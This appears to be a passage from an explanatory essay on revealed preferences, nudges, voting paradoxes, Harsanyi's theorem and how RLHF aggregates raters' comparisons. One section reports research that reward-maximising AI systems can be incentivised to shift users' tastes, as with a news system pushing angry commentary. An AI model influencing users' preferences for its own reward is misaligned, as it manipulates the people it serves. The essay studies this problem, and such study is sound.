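*x is better than y for a person if, in all the choices we admit as relevant, she never chooses y when x is available.*

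Suppose the hospital canteen can put either fruit or cake at the front of the counter, and the nurse chooses like this:

| What is on offer | Her choice with fruit at the front | Her choice with cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | fruit | cake |
| Fruit, sandwich | fruit | fruit |
| Cake, sandwich | cake | cake |
| Fruit, cake, sandwich | fruit | cake |

She never takes the sandwich when she could have fruit or cake, so by the rule both are better for her than the sandwich. But she sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the rule doesn't rank these two. It would rank fruit above cake if the hospital ignored her choices with cake at the front, and cake above fruit if the hospital ignored the other column.

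If she picks something from a menu under conditions we admit, the rule never ranks anything else on that menu as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more options. The rule also cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked fruit above cake, cake above the sandwich and the sandwich above fruit. She could then choose none of them when all three were on offer, because she never takes any of them when the one ranked above it is available.

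Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what counts as a condition by asking what would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment when she chooses doesn't carry over to someone else's choice, so it is a condition. Suppose she plans on Wednesday to have fruit on Thursday, but takes cake when Thursday comes. Wednesday's choice could be the better guide because she wasn't yet facing temptation, or Thursday's could be better because she didn't appreciate the cake until then. Her choices can't settle this, and asking her which one she would rather follow doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular moment too.

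### Deciding which choices to ignore

Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, a man chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice, because he may not have been able to read the written part. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they looked left instead of right, we don't infer that they wanted to be hit.

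The hospital has a good reason to ignore what the nurse chose with cake at the front if the cake stand hid the fruit from her, but not if she saw the fruit and the cake simply looked more appealing. The rule is the same in both cases, so the value judgment is made in deciding which choices to ignore. If the hospital ignores those choices because cake is unhealthy, it has decided in favor of fruit before applying the rule.

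It can be hard to establish even that someone has misunderstood her options. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden discusses an experiment in which Bernheim and two colleagues described equivalent investments in two ways. For example, $1,000 might pay out $3,870 after 20 years, or earn 7 per cent a year for 20 years. If someone valued the two differently and also misunderstood compound interest, the researchers trusted her valuation of the one described by its payout. Sugden objects that a payout and a rate of return are both correct ways to summarise an investment, and that someone with no financial training may not hold any belief about the payout that could be mistaken.

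A defender could test this by offering to sell people the figure they weren't shown. Someone deciding what the 7 per cent investment is worth to her might well pay to learn that it ends at $3,870, while someone who already knew the payout would have little reason to pay for the interest rate. If people behaved this way, they would be treating the payout as the more useful description. That would be a better reason to ignore the answers they gave when shown only the interest rate than a low score on a test of compound interest.

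### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists want a complete ranking, even where the choices that remain conflict. They treat the conflict as a sign of error and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the error, which Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on this idea in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes what people tend to choose by changing how they encounter their options, without taking any away. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

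Other versions are more mathematical. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers to a survey about medical risks violate the axioms of expected utility. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker propose fitting a model that includes common biases, such as giving losses extra weight, and then setting the biases to zero to infer what the patient "really" prefers.

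Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are harmless. If two energy companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Cake and fruit have no such ranking. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the two is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't determine which option is better overall, he makes no error by following his inclination to take the more prominent one. Removing Joe's errors may therefore leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is displayed.

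Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect a single consistent ranking to emerge are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent would form its preferences. Psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking doesn't imply that slow thinking can rank everything by itself.

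One reply is that we can often identify a person's mistake without assuming that there is a second agent inside them. For example, a nurse who looks at her phone until 1 a.m. might be annoyed about it every morning and have installed an app to lock it. Her annoyance and her decision to install the app are her own, and they are good evidence that she would rather sleep.

Thoma (2026) offers a more general reply in *The precision fallacy*. Thoma thinks purification fails when a person's desires are vague or she hasn't settled how to weigh them, even if purified preferences are the ones she ought to have, given her own desires and commitments, whether or not any part of her has them yet. Suppose you waver between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. Even if rationality requires you to settle on a ranking, it may not require any particular one. An economist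 who picks one and calls it your true preference commits what Thoma calls the precision fallacy. The economist's choice is also unlikely to be neutral, since writers on nudges tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option.

Sugden goes further and argues that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on context as much as their choice of snack does. This seems true of many canteen customers, who may have no view about cake until they see it. It is less convincing for the nurse, who consistently thinks she should sleep more, except at bedtime.

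### Judging by opportunity

Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, proposes asking how much a person is able to choose instead of which of her choices are best for her. By this standard, her position improves if she gains options and keeps all her old ones, whatever she then does with them. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30, when you can want a larger one without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. He addresses his argument to citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, not to a planner deciding what is good for them. He also models a market in which rational traders compete to profit from customers with incoherent preferences, and shows that it can meet his standard.

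The standard gives little guidance when neither set of options contains the other, a problem Crettez (2023) addresses in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*. If the canteen replaces cake with soup, some customers gain an option they wanted and others lose one. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology. People also sometimes want fewer options, as the nurse does when she locks her phone. Sugden could count the chance to buy the app as an opportunity, but she values the app because it removes an option after eleven.

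These views give the canteen manager different advice:

- Someone who purifies preferences puts fruit at the front if customers would choose it when thinking clearly.
- Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no reason to favour either layout for the customers' sake, unless one of them misleads people.
- Thoma allows the manager to favour fruit for the sake of health, but only openly and under democratic control, without claiming that it is what every customer really wants.
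- By Sugden's standard the layouts are equally good, since customers can buy the same food, but taking cake off the menu would leave them with less opportunity.

Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch raise the separate worry that a nudge may reduce a person's control over her own choices even when it improves her welfare, because it influences her by means other than persuasion. None of these objections applies to a sign that tells visitors to London to look right, since it gives them a fact they need and leaves the choice to them.

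### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have to interpret conflicting choices whenever they rank posts. Many predict which posts a user will share, reply to or spend time on, and so treat her behaviour as a revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even if the company only wants to make her happy.

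Their model gives each user two minds. The considered mind decides whether to open the app. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive mind moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered mind decides whether to stay. There is also a probability q after each post that the considered mind still wants more. While it does, a post is worth v to it on average, and the time it takes could have gone to something worth W. She therefore sees 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, on average, and then p/(1 − p) more that she doesn't:

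posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows four feeds when v is 1.4 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| Harder still to put down | 4/5 | 7/10 | 0 | 0 |

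A company that sees only how long she stays can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, her use rises until she suddenly quits. But if the feed also becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, engagement and value rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of feed to crisps and salad, because a host can refill a bowl of salad whenever it is empty without doing harm.

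The model defines a person's real preferences as those of her considered mind. This is reasonable for someone who regrets her evenings online, but it assumes an answer to the question Sugden and his opponents disagree about. An alternative is to ask people about particular posts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, while collecting its first ten tweets. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. People then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it and what emotions it expressed. The table gives the difference between the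 engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer. Those experiments measured time spent on the whole feed, so they don't show that the unwanted political tweets kept people there. The study is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want, and much weaker evidence that people dislike their feeds in general.

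Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but the decrease came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

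Nobody used these simulated feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A real company could also choose from far more than twenty tweets. Any lasting effects may also be small. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing how the feed ranked posts had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months.

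Stated preferences may be more considered than clicks and still be a bad basis for choosing what a feed shows. Someone can sincerely want never to see criticism of her own party. If a company shows her some anyway because it thinks voters should hear both sides, it is acting on a view about what is good for her or for the public, and it can't justify this by what she prefers.

### Choosing for a later self

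A choice can also change a person's preferences. In a 2006 essay on "big decisions", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His earlier preferences counted against the choice and his later ones in favour of it. His happiness doesn't prove that the earlier ones were mistaken, since he might have been just as content without a child.

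L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them. If you were deciding whether to become a vampire, all the vampires you asked might recommend it, but they would be judging as vampires, and you couldn't yet imagine what they were describing. Paul concludes that you can't assign such an outcome a utility in the usual way, and suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. Critics can reply that we often rely on other people's reports about things we can't imagine ourselves. Those reports help with the missing information but don't settle whose preferences should count.

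In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should value each possible life by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves in that life would give it. Suppose the nurse is offered a management job. She trained because she wanted to care for patients, and she dislikes the idea of managing, but she would come to love it.

| | Stay a nurse | Become a manager |
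|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Present self | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Future self in that job | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average with weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

If the nurse's past, present and future selves count equally, she should stay, and if her future self counts for most, she should take the job. Her future self might count for most because she will spend far longer as that self than she has left as her present one, but her past self gave up years to become a nurse, which is a reason for equal weights. Averaging also requires putting all these selves' utilities on one scale, which is as hard to justify as comparing the nurse's utilities with her friend's.

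Another problem is that a job can change the person who scores it. If a third job would dull her ambitions until almost anything satisfied her, her future self might give it 1. Giving that self less weight would avoid this result, but the reason would be that the change is bad for her, the same judgment needed to criticise preferences shaped by deprivation.

### Systems that change what people want

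The nurse at least chooses for herself, but a system that learns her preferences while serving her may change them without her choosing to. Suppose she rates a week of news at 5 and a week of angry commentary at 2, but after one week of commentary she would rate each later week of it at 9. Over ten weeks, the news would total 50 points and the commentary 83 (2 for the first week and 9 for each of the other nine). A system that maximises her total rating will therefore show her the commentary and change her tastes, although by her original ratings those ten weeks are worth only 20 points.

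In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Always using a person's original preferences would remove that incentive, but it would also stop the system from helping her after she had changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for, and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

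A cautious approach is to let a system influence a person only if, by the standards of every self she might become, the result is at least as good as leaving her alone. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with selves in place of framings, and it has a similar drawback, since a teenager who despises opera could veto anything that would lead her to love it at forty.

Asking for her consent is more promising when she wants to change, as when someone signs up for an opera course because she hopes to learn to enjoy opera. But consent is weaker evidence if she gives it after months of using the system, since the system may already have changed what she is willing to accept.

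## How can the preferences or values of many people be combined?

Even if every nurse on a ward knows what she wants and nobody has tampered with her preferences, the hospital can run only one rota. It must combine the nurses' rankings into a single decision, usually by voting.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three nurses rank three rotas: long shifts, short shifts, and split shifts with a gap in the middle of the day.

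| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | long | short | split |
| Beth | short | split | long |
| Carla | split | long | short |

Ana and Carla prefer long shifts to short ones, Ana and Beth prefer short to split, and Beth and Carla prefer split to long. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle like the stamp collector's, although each nurse's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the manager holds a vote between two rotas and then another between the winner and the third, the rota she keeps for last will win.

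Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions he wanted a rule to meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever complete and transitive rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: the result is itself complete and transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the result.
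4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result ranks A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting between pairs fails only the second.

One proof reuses the three nurses' rankings. A group is decisive if the result must follow it whenever its members agree, even if everyone else disagrees. By the Pareto condition, all the people together are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has Ana's ranking, the second part has Beth's, and everyone outside the group has Carla's. Both parts prefer short shifts to split ones, so the result must rank short above split. If the result ranks long at least as high as short,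 then by transitivity it ranks long above split, which only the first part wants. Otherwise it ranks short above long, which only the second part wants. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair. By independence, it would still prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third rota, and a further step extends its power to every pair. Repeating the argument leaves a decisive group of one, who is a dictator.

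Real rankings are often less varied than the theorem allows. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a cycle if an odd number of voters rank options along one line, each liking an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. If the rotas differed only in shift length, the middle nurse's favourite length would beat every other. Split shifts don't fit this pattern because they differ in something besides length. Discussion may help people agree on what the choice is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions polls taken before and after group deliberation that fit this idea, but it calls for more evidence.

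### Sixty against forty

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they cannot take account of how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, or whose preference is stronger. Arrow left this out deliberately because, he wrote, it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. Independence also requires a rule comparing two options to ignore how many others each person ranks between them, even though this may be a sign of how much they care. If Ana ranks six other rotas between long and short shifts and Carla ranks none, the rule cannot treat that as evidence that Ana cares more.

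Independence allows a rule to depend on facts about the options themselves. Suppose Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. A rule can satisfy independence and still favour the transfer when Peter is rich and Paul is poor, but oppose it when their positions are reversed. A stricter principle, on which only the pattern of preferences matters, would require the same verdict in both cases.

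Ignoring strength of preference can lead a group to choose an option with a much smaller total benefit. Suppose a hundred nurses vote on rotas A and B. Sixty of them would each gain 1 from having A instead of B, and the other forty would each gain 5 from having B instead of A. A wins by 60 votes to 40, but its total gain is 60, while B's would be 200. Majority rule produces the largest total when everyone has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that the total is largest if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake.

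This calculation assumes that the 1 and the 5 are on the same scale. The lottery method measures each nurse's utilities in an arbitrary unit, which can differ from nurse to nurse. Dividing the forty nurses' numbers by ten would therefore describe their preferences equally well, but A would then have the larger total, 60 to 20. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers things doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare utilities between people.

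Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. In the original example, B has the larger total unless a unit on the scale for the forty people is worth less than three tenths of a unit on the scale for the sixty. If A would save the sixty a short walk from the car park, and B would save the forty from losing their childcare, we can be confident that B has the larger total without knowing exactly how the two scales compare.

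Different rules also require different comparisons between people. To add up welfare, we must compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, applied to welfare, favours the option whose worst-off person is best off, so we must compare how well off people are.

| | Ana's welfare | Beth's welfare | Sum | Worst-off nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
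| Long shifts | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Short shifts | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The sum favours long shifts and Rawls's rule favours short ones. If we discover that Ana is much better off than we thought and add 10 to both her numbers, the sum still favours long shifts by 2. But Beth is now the worst-off nurse under either rota, so Rawls's rule also favours long shifts.

One way to get a common scale is to score each person's best option 1 and their worst option 0. This is easy to calculate but hard to defend. If one person's favourite food is cheap and another's is caviar, they would count as equally well off when each gets their favourite. People who have learned to want little would therefore have no claim to more.

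Another way is to have voters grade the options with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and to rank the options by their median grades. This rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had not covered it. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If Ana calls a rota "poor" and Beth calls it "acceptable", although they would be equally happy with it, we again face the problem of comparing one person's happiness with another's.

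### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group should nevertheless add up its members' utilities. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group's ranking does too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and that if everyone prefers one, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum,

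U = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Each U with a number is one person's utility, and each w is a fixed weight.

An example with two nurses shows why. Suppose the group's utility is 0 when both nurses' utilities are 0. An outcome with utilities of 1 for Ana and 0 for Beth has a group utility of 3, and the reverse has a group utility of 2. Tossing a coin between these outcomes gives each nurse an expected utility of 1/2 and the group an expected utility of 2.5. Both nurses are indifferent between the coin toss and an outcome that gives each of them 1/2 for certain. The group must be indifferent too, so the certain outcome also has a group utility of 2.5. That equals 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2, the sum of the nurses' utilities with weights of 3 and 2. The same holds for every mixture of outcomes, so the group's utility must be a linear function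 of the nurses' utilities.

Someone who cares about equality may reject the result, because it requires the group to be indifferent between a certain outcome that treats the nurses equally and a coin toss that always leaves one of them with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If it would be equally good to give a single prize to either nurse, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ana. Many people think the toss is fairer, and they can reasonably reply that a group's ranking need not satisfy independence for lotteries.

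The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone choosing impartially would imagine having the same chance of being each person. But doubling all Ana's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until we put everyone's utilities on a common scale.

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem isn't about welfare. In Sen's view, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, it is "primarily a representation theorem", a result about how a ranking can be expressed in numbers. The utilities represent how people rank lotteries, and nothing in the proof connects them with how well off people are. Suppose each nurse's utility is the square root of her welfare. Welfare levels of 9 and 1 then give utilities of 3 and 1, and welfare levels of 4 and 4 give utilities of 2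 and 2. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between the two outcomes, although total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. The formula adds up utilities, but it gives extra weight to the welfare of whoever is worse off, which a utilitarian would not do.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" has an independent, precise quantitative meaning. If it doesn't, there is no separate fact about whether Ana's welfare is 9 or 3, and we can use her utilities to define those numbers. Harsanyi would then have defended utilitarianism as fully as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but doesn't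 think it provides the support Harsanyi needs.

Greaves's defence seems right about everyday talk, since few people could say whether one improvement in their lives is exactly twice as large as another. But it makes utilitarianism less demanding than it sounded. If we define the size of a benefit by the risks a person would take to get it, the numbers we add up already include caution about losing what one has and concern for the worse off. Either way, we still need some other basis for comparing Ana with Beth.

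### Agreement that conflicts with rights

Arrow and Harsanyi both assume that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. In 1970 Sen showed that even this assumption can conflict with individual freedom. In his example, a man called Lewd would most like another man, Prude, to read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, while Prude would most like nobody to read it.

- Lewd: Prude reads it ≻ Lewd reads it ≻ nobody reads it.
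- Prude: nobody reads it ≻ Prude reads it ≻ Lewd reads it.

If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, the group must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", because Lewd does, and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", because Prude does. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the group's preferences form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid cycles and let at least two people each decide one private matter.

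One response is to disregard preferences about other people's private lives, much as one might disregard sadistic ones. Some critics instead object to how Sen represents rights. They argue that Lewd's right lets him choose which books he reads, but doesn't require society to rank the outcomes as he does. The men can then each do as they like, or agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't.

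Pooling values instead of preferences would help if both men said that adults should choose their own books. By their own standards, their wishes about what the other reads would then not count. But Prude may believe that the novel corrupts its readers and that decent people protect each other from it. In that case his wish to interfere comes from one of his values, and whoever combines values has to decide whether to respect it.

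### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People may also agree on an act only because their beliefs and values both differ. The economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in 1997. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each, losing is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. A man who thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so he wants to fight. But a man gains from the duel on average only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, which can't be true of both men.

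The men in the duel want the same kind of thing and disagree only about the facts. People can also agree because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. Suppose Ana and Beth both support a change to long shifts. Ana wants the hospital to use fewer agency nurses and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the change will lead to this. Beth wants it to use more of them and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will. If each values the outcome she wants at 1 and the opposite outcome at −1, each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the change also brings extra paperwork that each values at −0.1, each still expects to gain 0.5, so both still support it.

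If we instead combine the nurses' beliefs and values separately, the average of their probabilities is 1/2. Whatever the hospital does about agency nurses, one will gain 1 and the other will lose 1, so the gain and loss cancel and only the burden of the paperwork remains. The proposal that both nurses prefer is therefore worse than doing nothing according to their pooled beliefs and values. This is why Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum depends on people agreeing about probabilities.

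Whether the hospital should go ahead depends on why it asked. If it wants to let the staff run their own ward, their agreement is a good reason to adopt the plan, just as a signed contract would be. But their agreement is poor evidence that the plan would be good for them, because one of them is going to be disappointed. To find out what would be good for them, the hospital has to ask each nurse what she expects to happen and what she wants to happen, since a vote on the plan wouldn't show either.

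### Majorities for every reason but not for the conclusion

Suppose the hospital accepts this and asks people about their reasons. A committee of three agrees to introduce long shifts if and only if they are both safe for patients and good for staff.

| | Safe for patients? | Good for staff? | Introduce them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Beth | no | yes | no |
| Carla | yes | no | no |
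| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's judgments are consistent, but the committee's are not. The committee will introduce long shifts if it votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the problem to a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general version the discursive dilemma.

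Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when propositions are connected as these are, no rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, always return a complete and consistent set for the group, treat the members alike, and settle every proposition by the same method, based only on members' judgments of that proposition. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each claim would prevent the contradiction here, but this committee would then decide nothing.

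Voting on the reasons lets the hospital explain its decision to the staff and reconsider if new evidence shows that long shifts are unsafe. But it also results in a policy that two of the three members oppose. Carla can prevent this by pretending to think that long shifts are unsafe, so the method gives people an incentive to misreport their views on the reasons. Voting on the conclusion removes that incentive but leaves the committee without a reason it can give for its decision.

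Arrow's problem also applies to combining values. We can treat Ana's ranking as a set of judgments, such as "long shifts are preferable to short ones", and Arrow's theorem then follows from a more general theorem about combining judgments. The same difficulty can arise when people judge which of several values is more important, or which is wiser, as participants did in building the moral graph. But knowing people's reasons may make their disagreements easier to resolve. If Beth and Carla learn they oppose long shifts on different grounds, Carla can show Beth the evidence on patient safety, and Beth can ask Carla what would make the shifts easier on staff.

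### Many raters, one model

Developers of AI models combine preferences on a large scale, often without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of a model's responses. The developers then train a second program, a reward model, to give each response a score that predicts which one raters will choose, and they train the original model to produce high-scoring responses. Researchers first designed the method for one person's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers nearly always apply it to comparisons from many people.

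In 2024 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, the scores put responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets a point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C, and 40 rank them B ≻ C ≻ A.

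| | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B comes first, but without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, even though everyone would still rank A and B the same way. The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, so which of two responses scores higher can depend on which other responses the developers included. This isn't always a fault, because the 40 people who prefer B to A put C between them, which may be a sign that they dislike A strongly. But if C had been a slightly worse copy of A that everyone ranked just below it, A would have won by 160 points to 80, and that result would not have been evidence of how much anyone cared.

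The rule also rewards dishonesty, since a rater can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last. When critics raised this in the eighteenth century, Borda reportedly answered that he had designed the rule for honest people.

Comparisons can contain some information about how much people care, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If the sixty nurses who gain 1 from A and the forty who gain 5 from B follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the sixty choose A only 73 per cent of the time, while the forty choose B more than 99 per cent of the time. A therefore wins only 44 per cent of all comparisons, and the reward model gives B the higher score, which agrees with the sum of the gains. Comparisons contain less of this information when people choose more reliably. If β is 5, the sixty also choose A 99 per cent of the time, so A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets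 the higher score.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculate how much this can lower average utility, with each person's utility measured from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. Suppose β is 20 and there are 100 raters. Ninety-one get a utility of 0.01 from response A and 0 from B, while the other nine get 1 from B and 0 from A. The 91 choose A about 55 per cent of the time and the nine almost always choose B, so A wins 50.03 per cent of comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.0091, about a tenth of B's 0.09.

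Gölz and colleagues prove that, when β is large, no method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, achieves that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can have a distortion of about β even in the simplest setting. When developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit, depending on which pairs the raters compare. These results describe worst cases, not models in use, and they assume that one rater's 0.01 is comparable with another's. Still, they show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem.

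Combining raters' answers is also difficult because they are often judgments about a standard, such as whether a response is helpful or harmful, rather than reports of what the raters would like. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, they will call it harmless, and averaging all the answers will train the model to use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, who have more at stake and often know more about it. This is a sensible way to combine judgments of harm, but developers must first decide whom a response could harm.

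### Agreeing on standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate standards for each role it fills, as people already do for doctors and drivers. In their view, developers shouldn't try to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better, and refuse to help the user harm others.

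The nurses could do this with software that draws up their rota. They might never agree on how to weigh Ana's childcare against Beth's evening class, but they could agree that nobody should work a late shift followed by an early one, that everyone should get one weekend off in three, and that the software should give a reason when it refuses a request. They would not need a common scale of utility, and each could accept the rules for her own reasons. Within those rules, the software could still take account of each nurse's preferences.

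Rules can also protect people whose interests would be outweighed in a sum. Most users might enjoy a model that writes stories in breach of copyright, so adding up their enjoyment could favour building one. Negotiated standards could instead give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend this as a matter of mutual respect, or as a policy that everyone would favour after weighing its benefits and drawbacks.

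One worry is that people won't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects anyone else, its users can each have their own version. Where it does affect others, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards, and they think people are more likely to agree on standards than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible, since countries with very different religions have similar traffic laws. When actual negotiation is impractical, they suggest relying on what people would agree to. That brings back the difficulty with idealised preferences, because somebody has to decide how informed and how reasonable the imagined negotiators are.

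People's starting positions also matter. A nurse who can't afford to lose her job may accept a rota that a nurse with savings would refuse. If the hospital then cites her agreement as proof that the rota is fair, it ignores why she agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require a fair starting position, and their more demanding version requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Both requirements depend on judgments about fairness that can't come from the negotiation itself.

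### Who sets the floor?

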